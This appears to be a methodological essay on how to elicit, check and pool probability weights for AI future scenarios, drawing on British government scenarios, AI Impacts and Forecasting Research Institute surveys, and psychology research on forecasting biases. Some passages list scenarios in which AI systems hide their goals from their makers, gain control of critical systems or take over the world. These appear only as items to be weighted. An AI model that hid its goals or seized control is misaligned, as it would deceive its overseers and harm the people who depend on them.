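| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 27 |
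| AI 'Wild West' | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 28 |

Adding the gaps makes Knife's Edge the closest story, though in it AI is rapidly becoming part of everyday life. Squaring them makes it AI Disrupts the Workforce, which fits poorly with a world where hardly anyone uses AI. A weight on either story would include futures that contradict its title. For the 2026 set, the office at least separated job losses from AI use, so a scenario can now score high on one and low on the other.

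Fewer features make the task easier. The Centre for Future Generations bases its scenarios mainly on whether automated research makes AI improve fast or only gradually, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. These two features give four combinations, which would form a partition if the boundaries were clear. But the centre wrote five scenarios, so they can't match the four combinations one to one, and each scenario has two different endings.

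The endings also blur the boundaries between scenarios. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In one ending, a last enormous training run brings only modest gains and investors pull out. In the other, the same run produces an AI agent that works reliably for much longer, and a rival matches it within four months. Both endings belong to Plateau, although AI stays limited only in the first. The Big AI scenario has "a few dominant companies", so it fits neither the category with a single actor nor the one that suggests a more open field. The stories are useful for discussion, but a forecaster who gave Plateau 30% would have to say which ending she meant.

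### Weighting the trajectories before the branches

A publisher can keep a set of scenarios with several features if it asks forecasters about one feature at a time. Forecasters first give weights to a partition based on a single feature, such as the three ranges of the task count. For each range, they then estimate how likely the next feature is if the count falls in that range. The probability of a combination is the product of these two probabilities. The second has to be conditional because one feature can make another more likely.

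In the table, a forecaster has done this for heavy job losses. The numbers are made up. The publisher would also have to define "heavy job losses", for example as unemployment above a stated rate.

| Trajectory | Probability | Chance of heavy job losses, given the trajectory | Trajectory with heavy job losses | Trajectory without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 30% | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Continued | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
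| Taken off | 20% | 70% | 14% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 37% | 63% |

A world with rapid progress and few job losses fitted none of the five stories, but it is now one of the six combinations, with a probability of 6%. The six probabilities add up to 100% because exactly one of the combinations must occur.

This method also prevents a misunderstanding about Take-Off. It is the only British scenario in which AI outperforms experts, so a forecaster who thinks such progress 20% likely must assign the full 20% to Take-Off. She then appears to give the same 20% to AI systems that have gained significant control over critical systems and hide their goals. If she thinks that outcome 30% likely given such progress, her actual figure is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If she had to give Take-Off a single weight, 20% would overstate her probability of losing control more than threefold, and 6% would understate her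 probability of rapid progress by the same factor.

The drawback is the number of questions. Three trajectories with two outcomes each for jobs, safety and market concentration make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and few respondents will think carefully about all of them. The publisher should therefore include only the features that would change somebody's decision. A labour ministry may need only the table above, while a ministry of defence might drop jobs and split the scenarios by who controls the technology. The publisher can keep the stories as illustrations of particular combinations, provided that each weight applies only to the combination and not to the story's other details.

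### Conditions that readers may not notice

Even a well-built set of scenarios may rest on assumptions that its percentages don't show. The Government Office for Science wrote its 2025 scenarios "policy off", with no new British policy, because officials need to see what would happen without a policy in order to test one. Any weights on them would therefore assume that Britain adopts no new policy, yet the office calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out largely benign scenarios, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. Weights that added up to 100% would therefore have put all the probability on five scenarios with serious problems. The 2026 scenarios also assume no British intervention, though the office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

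To remove the condition, a forecaster needs two more estimates. Suppose she thinks heavy job losses in Britain are 40% likely if the government does nothing new and 25% likely if it acts, and she is 90% sure that it will act. Her overall probability is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 25% = 26.5%

A headline quoting the 40% would make her sound much more pessimistic than she is. The condition hardly matters for other questions, such as how capable American and Chinese systems become. British policy has little influence on that, though it can do a lot for British workers.

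Whether to remove it depends on the reader. The British government is choosing its own policy, so it can sensibly start from the 40% and compare that with the 25% to see what action would achieve. A pension fund deciding whether to invest in Britain has no say in the policy, so it needs the 26.5%.

The economic scenarios also depend on conditions. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophes, politics, business cycles and financial crises out of their model, and assume no rapid advance in robots. They also omit some of the ways AI research could speed itself up, so the model can't produce explosive growth. The extreme scenario is therefore not an upper limit. An investor who gave it 10% would have to decide whether that included a world with equally capable AI in which share prices collapsed in 2028.

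A condition can also be part of the question, as in a survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, published in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers were to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held, and to say how likely each of several routes to it was:

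- a single hostile AI system takes over the world
- many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, take control from people
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about
- AI makes a war between people more destructive
- someone deliberately misuses AI
- some other scenario

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five described routes and 20% for "other scenarios", so the list had missed much of what worried the researchers. Some of them described their other scenarios in comments, and most of those scenarios had never been published.

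The designers tried to keep the routes separate. For example, the third route excluded any case in which one of the first two also occurred, and misuse excluded wars that would not have happened without AI. But they acknowledged that the scenarios could still overlap. If many influence-seeking systems took control and one of them then defeated the rest, a respondent could reasonably choose either of the first two routes. One designer later confirmed in a comment that a question had combined the risk of using too much AI with the risk of using too little, and said the instructions should have made this clear.

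The percentages in this survey assume that AI causes a catastrophe, so a reader who wants the overall chance of a scenario has to multiply its percentage by the chance of such a catastrophe. A weight of 10% becomes 0.2% for someone who puts that chance at 2%, and 5% for someone who puts it at 50%. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since they first worked in the field, but this doesn't show that they now think the scenario less likely overall. Suppose a researcher used to think a catastrophe 10% likely and attributed half of that to a hostile system, and now thinks a catastrophe 20% likely and attributes a quarter of that to it. Her weight for this scenario has halved, but the chance she gives to a hostile system destroying humanity's future is still 5%.

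## Asking people for weights, and how the question changes the answer

A publisher with clear boundaries or a matching rule still has to get the weights from people. Some procedures suit a survey of thousands and others suit an afternoon with one forecaster, and the choice affects the weights. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people give different probabilities for the same event depending on the list of options, the amount of detail and the form of the answer. In surveys about AI, such changes have moved the typical answer by decades.

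### Dividing 100 points

The simplest procedure is to have respondents divide 100 points among the scenarios. The organiser first shows them every description, the date on which the scenarios will be judged, and the rule for deciding which one came true. Respondents then write a number beside each scenario, and the form accepts only a total of 100. Finally, they explain their numbers in a sentence or two, so the organiser can see whether they understood the question.

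*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected weights in much this way in its survey of economists, which used LEAP's three scenarios. Respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best overall match for AI at the end of 2030, and the paper reports their answers as probabilities. This supports reading the economists' 14.0% for rapid progress as the probability that a panel would judge that scenario the best match.

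Allocating points works well with a short list and many respondents. Someone who has to spread 100 points over 15 scenarios will hardly think about whether the ninth deserves three points or five. Respondents also see all the options side by side, so the list itself can influence their answers. But allocating points is the only one of the three procedures here that works for whole stories, since a story has no single number to forecast.

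### Drawing a distribution and cutting it

If the scenarios are ranges of something measurable, respondents don't need to see them at all. Take the list of 100 cognitive tasks from the revised British trajectories, where fewer than 50 tasks counts as slowed progress, 50 to 94 as continued progress and 95 or more as take-off. The organiser can ask a forecaster about the number of tasks and work out the weights afterwards:

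1. She names a low count that she is 90% sure the true count will exceed, and a high count that she gives only a 10% chance of being exceeded.
2. She names her median. It comes after the extremes because people who start from a central guess tend to stay too close to it.
3. The organiser draws a curve through the three points and shows it to her.
4. He reads off the probability on each side of every boundary and asks whether she accepts the result.

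Suppose she answers 35, 93 and 62. If we join these points and the maximum of 100 with straight lines, the weights are about 31% for slowed progress, 61% for continued progress and 8% for take-off. If the publisher later decides that take-off should start at 90 tasks, it can recalculate the take-off weight, now about 15%, without asking her again.

The weights at the ends depend heavily on how the organiser fits a curve to the answers. Adamczewski (2024) gives an example in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using data from AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. Respondents give three points on a curve, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of some achievement. Earlier analysts had fitted a type of curve that can match any two such points but often not all three. One respondent put the chance of an achievement within 150 years at 90%, but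 the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A scenario of "later than that, or never" would therefore have got a weight of 0.02%, although the respondent's answer implied 10%.

Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. This made little difference to the group's overall forecast, but a publisher who wants weights for extreme scenarios should still use such a curve, or ask directly for the probability at each boundary.

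A distribution suits dates, test scores and growth rates, especially if the boundaries may change later. It doesn't work for a scenario such as "AI systems hide their goals from their makers", which can't be placed on a scale.

### Working along a tree

A forecaster can also break the question into steps and multiply conditional probabilities. She picks one or two events that would strongly affect the outcome, estimates the chance of each, and weights the scenarios separately for each combination of events. The table shows a small tree for the same three trajectories, with made-up numbers. The two events are that spending on computing power for AI keeps growing at its recent pace until the end of 2028, and that AI systems do most AI research by mid-2029.

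| Spending keeps growing | AI does most AI research | Chance of this route | Slowed | Continued | Taken off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60%) | Yes (30%) | 18% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Yes (60%) | No (70%) | 42% | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| No (40%) | Yes (10%) | 4% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| No (40%) | No (90%) | 36% | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| **Weight of the scenario** | | 100% | 34% | 51% | 15% |

The chance of the top route is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. To get the weight for take-off, she multiplies the chance of each route by the chance of take-off on that route and adds the results:

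0.18 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.02 ≈ 15%

She can also use the tree to find which estimate deserves more thought. If she raised the chance of automated research, given continued spending, from 30% to 50%, take-off would rise from 15% to about 20%. If she had divided 100 points and given take-off 20, the tree would show one belief that might explain the difference, though neither figure is automatically better.

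A tree gives too low a probability when the forecaster follows only the most obvious route to an outcome. The top row alone gives take-off 9%, so she would miss the other six percentage points. Long trees also compound small errors. If she sets each of five successive probabilities a tenth too low, their product is about 41% too low. The procedure therefore suits a few patient forecasters and a short chain of events, and few members of the public would finish it.

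### Detail that makes a scenario seem likelier

Adding an event to a scenario can't make it more probable, but it often makes it seem so. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations that year. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating, of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The analysts gave the longer description more than three times the probability, although every future that fits it also fits the shorter one.

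None of the analysts contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and analysts who saw only the break apparently didn't think of an equally good one. Some critics of these experiments argue that people take "probable" to mean something closer to "makes sense as a story". If so, the error comes more from the wording than from people's reasoning, but a publisher who asks how probable a vivid scenario is will still get an inflated answer.

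Something similar may have happened in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents randomly received one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the broad version, they estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, and the median answer was 5%. In a narrower version, they estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI systems would cause it. The median there was 10%, although the broad version includes this cause and every other one. Many respondents choose round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

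M. Granger Morgan and David Keith applied these findings to energy scenarios in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). Past projections of energy use had systematically given ranges that were too narrow. Morgan and Keith argued that detailed storylines, which usually came without probabilities, were more likely to narrow people's view of the future, although analysts often wrote them to widen it. The more detail a story has, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Someone who reads a story in which AI takes off because one company automates its research may not think of take-off through a new type of chip or many small improvements at a dozen companies.

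Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from general experiments on judgement and the record of energy forecasts, not from a test of readers with and without storylines. A publisher could run that test cheaply by giving half the respondents the bare outcome, such as "95 or more of the 100 tasks", and the other half the same outcome with its story. If respondents give the outcome more weight when they see the story, the bare version is safer to publish.

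It also helps to ask for numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the combination the higher figure. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, only 25% did. An organiser can ask a forecaster to imagine 100 ways the next five years could go, then say in how many of them AI takes off, and in how many of *those* AI also hides its goals. Because she counts the second group from within the first, she can see that the second number can't be larger.

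### Scenarios missing from the list

People also find it hard to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures were due to each branch. The full diagram had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Other groups saw a version with three of the named branches removed, so those problems belonged under "all other". The researchers also tested experienced car mechanics.

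| Respondents and diagram | "All other" in the full diagram | What "all other" should have been in the shorter diagram | What respondents gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students, without the battery, fuel and other engine branches | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics, without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches | 6% | 44% | 22% |

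Most of the missing probability went to the branches that were still visible. When students were no longer shown the ignition system or the starter, for example, the share of failures they blamed on the battery rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics did better than the students, but even they gave "all other" only about half the probability it should have had, although they dealt with the subject every day. AI researchers have no comparable experience of 2030, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

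An "anything else" option is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since the respondents had one and still put too little weight on it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents put 20% on "other scenarios", more than on any described route, but even that may have been too low. A publisher can help by asking about the residual scenario before the others and printing a few examples of what belongs in it. A publisher can also give part of the sample a longer list that describes two or three of those examples separately. If the weights on those examples add up to much more than the other respondents put under "anything else", the shorter list led people to give them too little weight.

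### The pull towards equal shares

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein explained their result by saying that people don't think about what they can't see. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested another explanation, that people start by giving every branch the same probability and then adjust too little. An equal share is about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. Respondents could therefore have all the causes of engine trouble in mind and still give too little to "all other", because it is only one branch.

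In five studies, Fox and Clemen found the effect both with separate events and with ranges of a number. The ranges covered every value, so no possibility was hidden. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities.

One can write the effect as a formula:

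answer = s × equal share + (1 − s) × belief

Here s is the strength of the pull, from 0 for someone who ignores the list to 1 for someone who gives every option the same weight. Suppose s was 0.2 when the economists gave rapid progress 14.0%. The equal share for one scenario out of three is 33.3%, so their underlying belief would be (14.0 − 0.2 × 33.3) / 0.8, or about 9%. If the organisers had split "rapid" into "rapid" and "very rapid", those two of the four scenarios would have had an equal share of 50%. Their combined weight would have been 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 9.2, or about 17%.

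A best-match weight can rise after such a split even if respondents answer perfectly, but the weight of a scenario with fixed boundaries shouldn't. "95 or more tasks" covers the same futures as "95 to 98" and "99 or 100" together, so any difference between its weight and their combined weight must come from how respondents answer.

For this reason, a publisher with fixed boundaries should give a randomly chosen half of the sample a second partition. The two results then yield an estimate of the pull:

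s = difference between the two answers / difference between the two equal shares

In the example, that is (17.3 − 14.0) / (50 − 33.3) = 0.2, and the publisher can work back to the 9%. The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong in both halves, which may not be true. Even without the correction, printing "14% on one list and 17% on another" gives readers a better idea of how firm the number is than printing 14.0%.

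### Scenarios judged one at a time

An organiser can avoid the influence of the list by showing each respondent one scenario and asking only for its probability. This would also address Bouchard's suspicion, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that the ambitious "slow progress" description had raised the answers. If some respondents saw that description alone, without its label, and gave the chance that AI would be at least that capable, they could not infer from its place on the list that it was the minimum. Another participant in the discussion suggested describing slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI could already do. That would have separated disagreement about current abilities from disagreement about future progress, which a single weight combines. Murphy replied that the institute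 was testing the effects of framing within LEAP and would publish the results.

Single scenarios bring a different problem, which Philip Tetlock describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had political experts do the kind of exercise that consultants recommend for opening minds. In one case, they considered the future of Canada, including the possibility that Quebec would leave. The experts divided the broad possibilities into more specific scenarios, imagined how each might come about, and judged how likely it was. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive scenarios added up to well over one.

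The exercise had the greatest effect on experts whom Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, rejected the scenarios that didn't fit it, so their forecasts changed less. Foxes had forecast better than hedgehogs before the exercise. It made their forecasts worse because they gave extra probability to imagined upheavals, most of which never happened.

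Morgan and Keith feared that a story would make people neglect other futures, while Tetlock's experts ended up judging too many futures likely. Both can happen because people give too much probability to whatever they have just imagined in detail. If they imagine one story, they give the alternatives too little probability, but if they consider several in turn, they raise the probability of each and the total exceeds 100%.

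The remedy is to have respondents judge each scenario alone, then show them all their answers with the total and ask them to adjust the figures until they add up to 100%. Suppose a respondent gives four scenarios 50%, 45%, 40% and 25%, which total 160%. Dividing each by 1.6 gives 31%, 28%, 25% and 16%, but this assumes that she inflated every answer in the same proportion. She may well have inflated the dramatic ones more, and only she can say. Before she adjusts a figure, the organiser can also ask her to spend as long imagining how the scenario might *fail* to happen as she spent imagining how it would.

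### Percentages, odds and dates

In AI surveys, the form of the answer has sometimes mattered more than the scenarios. The largest effect comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a report by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute on a forecasting tournament. They also asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. Another group saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

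One explanation is that people who think an event extremely unlikely still write a small whole number when a form asks for a percentage. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the organization's survey, doubted that this undermined her own results, in which AI researchers also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. She argued that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many of the researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers also stood for tiny probabilities. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI had had the most time to notice such a mistake, but they gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. As far as she knew, nobody had replicated the effect.

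Her argument about rounding is strong for researchers who work with numbers every day, but weaker for the public. It also leaves open which of the public's answers was better. The lightning example may have lowered answers, just as the percentage format raised them. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A new version could give one group the "1 in X" format without any examples.

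The format probably matters much less for scenario weights between 10% and 90%, but it could matter a great deal for an extreme or residual scenario. If such a scenario gets a weight of 1% or 2%, the publisher should ask some respondents to give the probability as "1 in X" before anyone bases a budget on the figure.

AI Impacts' survey also contains the best-known example of wording affecting forecast dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when people could build machines that do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations shouldn't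 be later. Yet the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and only in 2116 for occupations.

The gap appears in more than one survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a paper on the 2016 survey, the forecasts reached a 50% probability for all occupations only after 122 years. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, both dates have moved closer but are still 56 years apart.

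| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest results come from 1,580 researchers, about 8% of those the organisers invited. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wordings explain part of it. Respondents may think of a list of test problems when they read "every task", but of nurses, priests and judges when they read "every occupation". The authors also think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, a long time in this field, but their age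 doesn't explain a gap between two questions in the same survey.

Adamczewski reports the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Researchers asked for the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years gave a median of 30%, but the median was 2% when the question was about every occupation. A publisher could therefore give a "full automation by 2043" scenario a weight of 30% or 2%, depending on whether its definition says "tasks" or "occupations".

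Asking for a date instead of a probability also changes the answer. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which a milestone would be 50% likely, and the other half for its probability by a fixed year. Researchers asked for a date said there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years, while those asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%. For machines doing every occupation, the median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away, but the median probability within 50 years was 10%. People who give probabilities for fixed years are consistently more cautious, and neither group's answers are obviously right.

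Adamczewski combines the answers on tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He found that journalists and others had quoted the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one, and a single forecast makes such selective quoting harder. But he was only moderately confident that merging was an improvement. It hides how differently researchers answered what should be nearly the same question. A publisher would do better to print both results, and add the merged figure if readers need one number.

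AI Impacts takes two precautions that suit any request for weights. Each time it runs its survey, it includes several wordings and assigns respondents to them at random, so that a difference between the answers reflects the wording and not the people. Before the survey starts, it also has test respondents think aloud as they answer and say what they take each question to mean. A few such interviews might have shown that some people misread LEAP's question about the panel's votes.

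### Coherence checks

Once the answers are in, an organiser can test whether each person's numbers fit together. Karger and colleagues did this with their economic forecasts. Each respondent had given a weight for each of the three AI scenarios, a forecast of growth and other outcomes under each scenario, and an overall forecast with no scenario assumed. The researchers checked that the weights added up to 100%. They then looked for seven warning signs in the rest:

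- The overall forecast differs greatly from the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by the person's own probabilities.
- The overall forecast lies outside the range of the three scenario forecasts.
- The forecasts don't rise or fall steadily from slow to moderate to rapid progress.
- The effect of faster AI progress runs in the opposite direction to the one that more than 85% of the sample expects.
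- The effect runs in one direction for 2030 and in the other for 2050.
- A forecast is extreme enough to be a typing error, such as annual growth above 30%.
- The unemployment rate and the shares of three kinds of job add up to more than 100%.

Only some of these are mistakes in logic. An economist could reasonably expect moderate progress to create jobs and rapid progress to destroy them, which would set off the third warning. The researchers therefore emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers had set off a warning, showed them those answers, and told them not to change any that reflected their real views. Anyone who spent a long time on revisions could receive another $50. The researchers didn't contact members of the public.

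In the end they excluded answers only when the overall forecast fell outside the range of the scenario forecasts. Suppose someone expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% under the three scenarios and 5% overall. One of the three scenarios has to be the best match, so no set of weights can produce 5%. For growth in 2030, this rule excluded 11 of the 159 experts and superforecasters and 106 of the 401 members of the public. The experts had a chance to correct their answers, so the difference doesn't measure how much better they reason. Still, more than a quarter of the public gave inconsistent forecasts, even though the growth question is simpler than many questions about AI.

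The checks changed the overall results very little. The economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the AI experts' fell from 4.0% to 3.7%. The largest change among the experts' and superforecasters' growth figures was in the superforecasters' forecast for 2050, which fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The median forecasts without an assumed scenario hardly changed. This is reassuring about the medians, which a few careless answers can't shift far. The paper makes this comparison for growth and for the share of people in the labour force, but not for the scenario weights.

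The first of the seven warnings is the only one that uses the weights, and the researchers set it very loosely. It appears only if the gap between the stated and implied forecasts is more than five times the stated forecast. Suppose a respondent gives the scenarios weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, expects growth of 2%, 10% and 30% under them, and forecasts 2.5% overall. Her answers imply a forecast of 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 13.6%. The gap is 11.1 points, and the warning requires more than 12.5. She also passes the exclusion test because her overall forecast lies between 2% and 30%, although she evidently doesn't believe her weights or has forgotten them.

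A stricter limit, such as one percentage point for growth, would flag her answers. It would also flag those of some careful people, because the respondents gave medians, and a weighted average of medians need not equal the overall median. The organiser should therefore use the stricter limit to decide whom to email rather than whom to exclude. The email could show the respondent the 13.6% and ask which of her numbers she wants to change.

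Even a strict coherence check only compares answers that one person gave on one version of the survey. The researchers who put full automation in 2047 and those who put it in 2116 were mostly different people answering different questions, and each of them could have passed every check. Coherence checks can catch slips and forgotten weights, but the only way to detect that the question has shifted everyone's answers is to give a second wording to other respondents, chosen at random.

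## Combining several people's weights

Even if every respondent passes the coherence checks, a survey of 100 people produces 100 sets of weights. Publishers usually print one set, so they have to combine the answers, which is called **pooling**. The choice of pooling rule alone can raise a scenario's weight by more than half.

### Three pooling rules

The table shows three made-up respondents and the results of three common rules.

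| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 30% | 33% | 37% | 100% |
| **Median** | 20% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| **Normalised geometric mean** | 28% | 38% | 34% | 100% |

The arithmetic mean adds up the weights that n people give a scenario and divides by n:

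pooled weight = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle answer for each scenario. The geometric mean multiplies the weights and takes the nth root:

g = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In the example, g is 22.9% for slow, 31.1% for moderate and 27.6% for rapid progress. These add up to 81.6%, so the rule divides each by the total to make them sum to 100%, which is what "normalised" means. The most likely scenario depends on the rule. The arithmetic mean is highest for rapid progress, the geometric mean is highest for moderate progress, and the medians tie.

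The medians add up to 80% because the middle person is different for each scenario. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If three people answer (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), every scenario has a median of 50%, for a total of 150%. In the economists' survey, Karger and colleagues report medians of 30%, 50% and 10% for their economists and AI experts together, which leaves 10% unassigned. A publisher could scale the medians up to 100%, but this assumes that the missing points should be divided in proportion to the medians. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most of LEAP's questions but use averages for the scenarios to keep the total at 100%.

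The median has the advantage that a few extreme or careless answers hardly change it, whereas the arithmetic mean counts them in full. The economists' 14.0% for rapid progress is a mean. Their median is 10.0%, and the mean is higher because a quarter of them gave 20% or more. Two newspapers could therefore correctly report 10% and 14% from the same answers.

In AI Impacts' survey of dates, Adamczewski found that the median gives a lower probability than the mean for early years and a higher one for late years. If a publisher split the pooled curve into early, middle and late scenarios, using the median would therefore give less weight to the early and late ones. Adamczewski used the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He had very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

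### When the list of scenarios changes the result

Suppose two experts both give slow progress a 50% chance, but one gives moderate and rapid progress 49% and 1%, and the other gives them 1% and 49%. The geometric means are 50% for slow progress and √(49 × 1) = 7% for each of the other two. These total 64%, so rescaling them to total 100% gives slow progress a pooled weight of 50 / 64, or about 78%.

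If the publisher first merges moderate and rapid progress into "faster than slow", both experts give 50% to each option, and the combined weight for slow progress is 50%. The 78% is hard to defend as a summary of two people who both said 50%. The geometric mean shrinks the weight of any scenario on which people disagree, and normalising then raises the weight of the scenarios on which they agree. So when experts agree on the probability of slow progress and disagree only about how fast progress would otherwise be, the combined weight for slow progress can be higher than any of them believes.

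The median also depends on how the scenarios are grouped. The three respondents in the table give slow and moderate progress a combined weight of 90%, 70% and 30%, so the median is 70%, but the separate medians for the two scenarios add up to 50%.

The arithmetic mean avoids this problem. It gives slow progress 50% whether the other two scenarios are kept separate at 25% each or merged at 50%. A theorem from 1981 shows that, with at least three possible outcomes, only weighted arithmetic averages always give the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. This matters to a publisher who may later split "rapid" into two scenarios. Splitting can already change respondents' answers, and a geometric pool would add a second change unrelated to their answers.

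### The case for geometric pooling

Geometric pooling has two advantages of its own. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) lists them as "externally Bayesian" and "independence preserving".

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the final weight is the same whether the weights are updated on new evidence before or after the publisher pools them. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress 10% and another gives it 50%. A new AI system then passes a difficult test, and both experts think this result is four times as likely if progress will be rapid as if it won't. Each multiplies her odds by four, so the first goes from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 31% (4 to 9), and the second from 50% to 80%.

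| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63% | 55% |
| Normalised geometric mean | 57% | 57% |

With the arithmetic mean, updating last month's pooled weight gives 63%, while asking both experts again and pooling their new weights gives 55%. With the geometric mean, both methods give 57%.

A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the 63% contains useful information. A simple average assumes that each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust. The second expert thought the test result more likely beforehand, so she deserves more trust once it occurs. Updating the pooled figure gives her that extra weight, which is lost if both experts are asked again and their new answers are averaged equally. The order of averaging and updating matters under this rule because the test result is also evidence about the experts.

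The arithmetic mean can similarly fail to preserve independence. Suppose two experts both think that AI progress has no bearing on whether the United States and China sign a treaty. One gives rapid progress and the treaty 20% each, so the chance of both is 4%. The other gives them 80% each, so the chance of both is 64%. The arithmetic mean gives each event 50% and the two together 34%, which makes the treaty 68% likely if progress is rapid. The mean therefore links the two events, although neither expert thinks they are linked. Geometric pooling over the four combinations of outcomes gives the two together 25%, and the treaty stays at 50% whether or not progress is rapid.

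The geometric mean is also more sensitive to very low probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, two people give an event 10% and 1%, and the second then lowers her answer to 0.1%. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5.1%, while the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The combined estimate should probably reflect her change if she knows something that makes the event ten times less likely, but if she is merely overconfident, she has lowered it for no good reason.

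The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers the same pair of answers, 1% and 10%, from two experts when the reader doesn't know which one to trust. It calls the geometric answer of 3.2% bad and recommends the simple average. The simple average is correct if one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, because the chance of the event is then half of 1% plus half of 10%. It is less convincing if each expert has evidence that the other lacks, since both could then be partly right.

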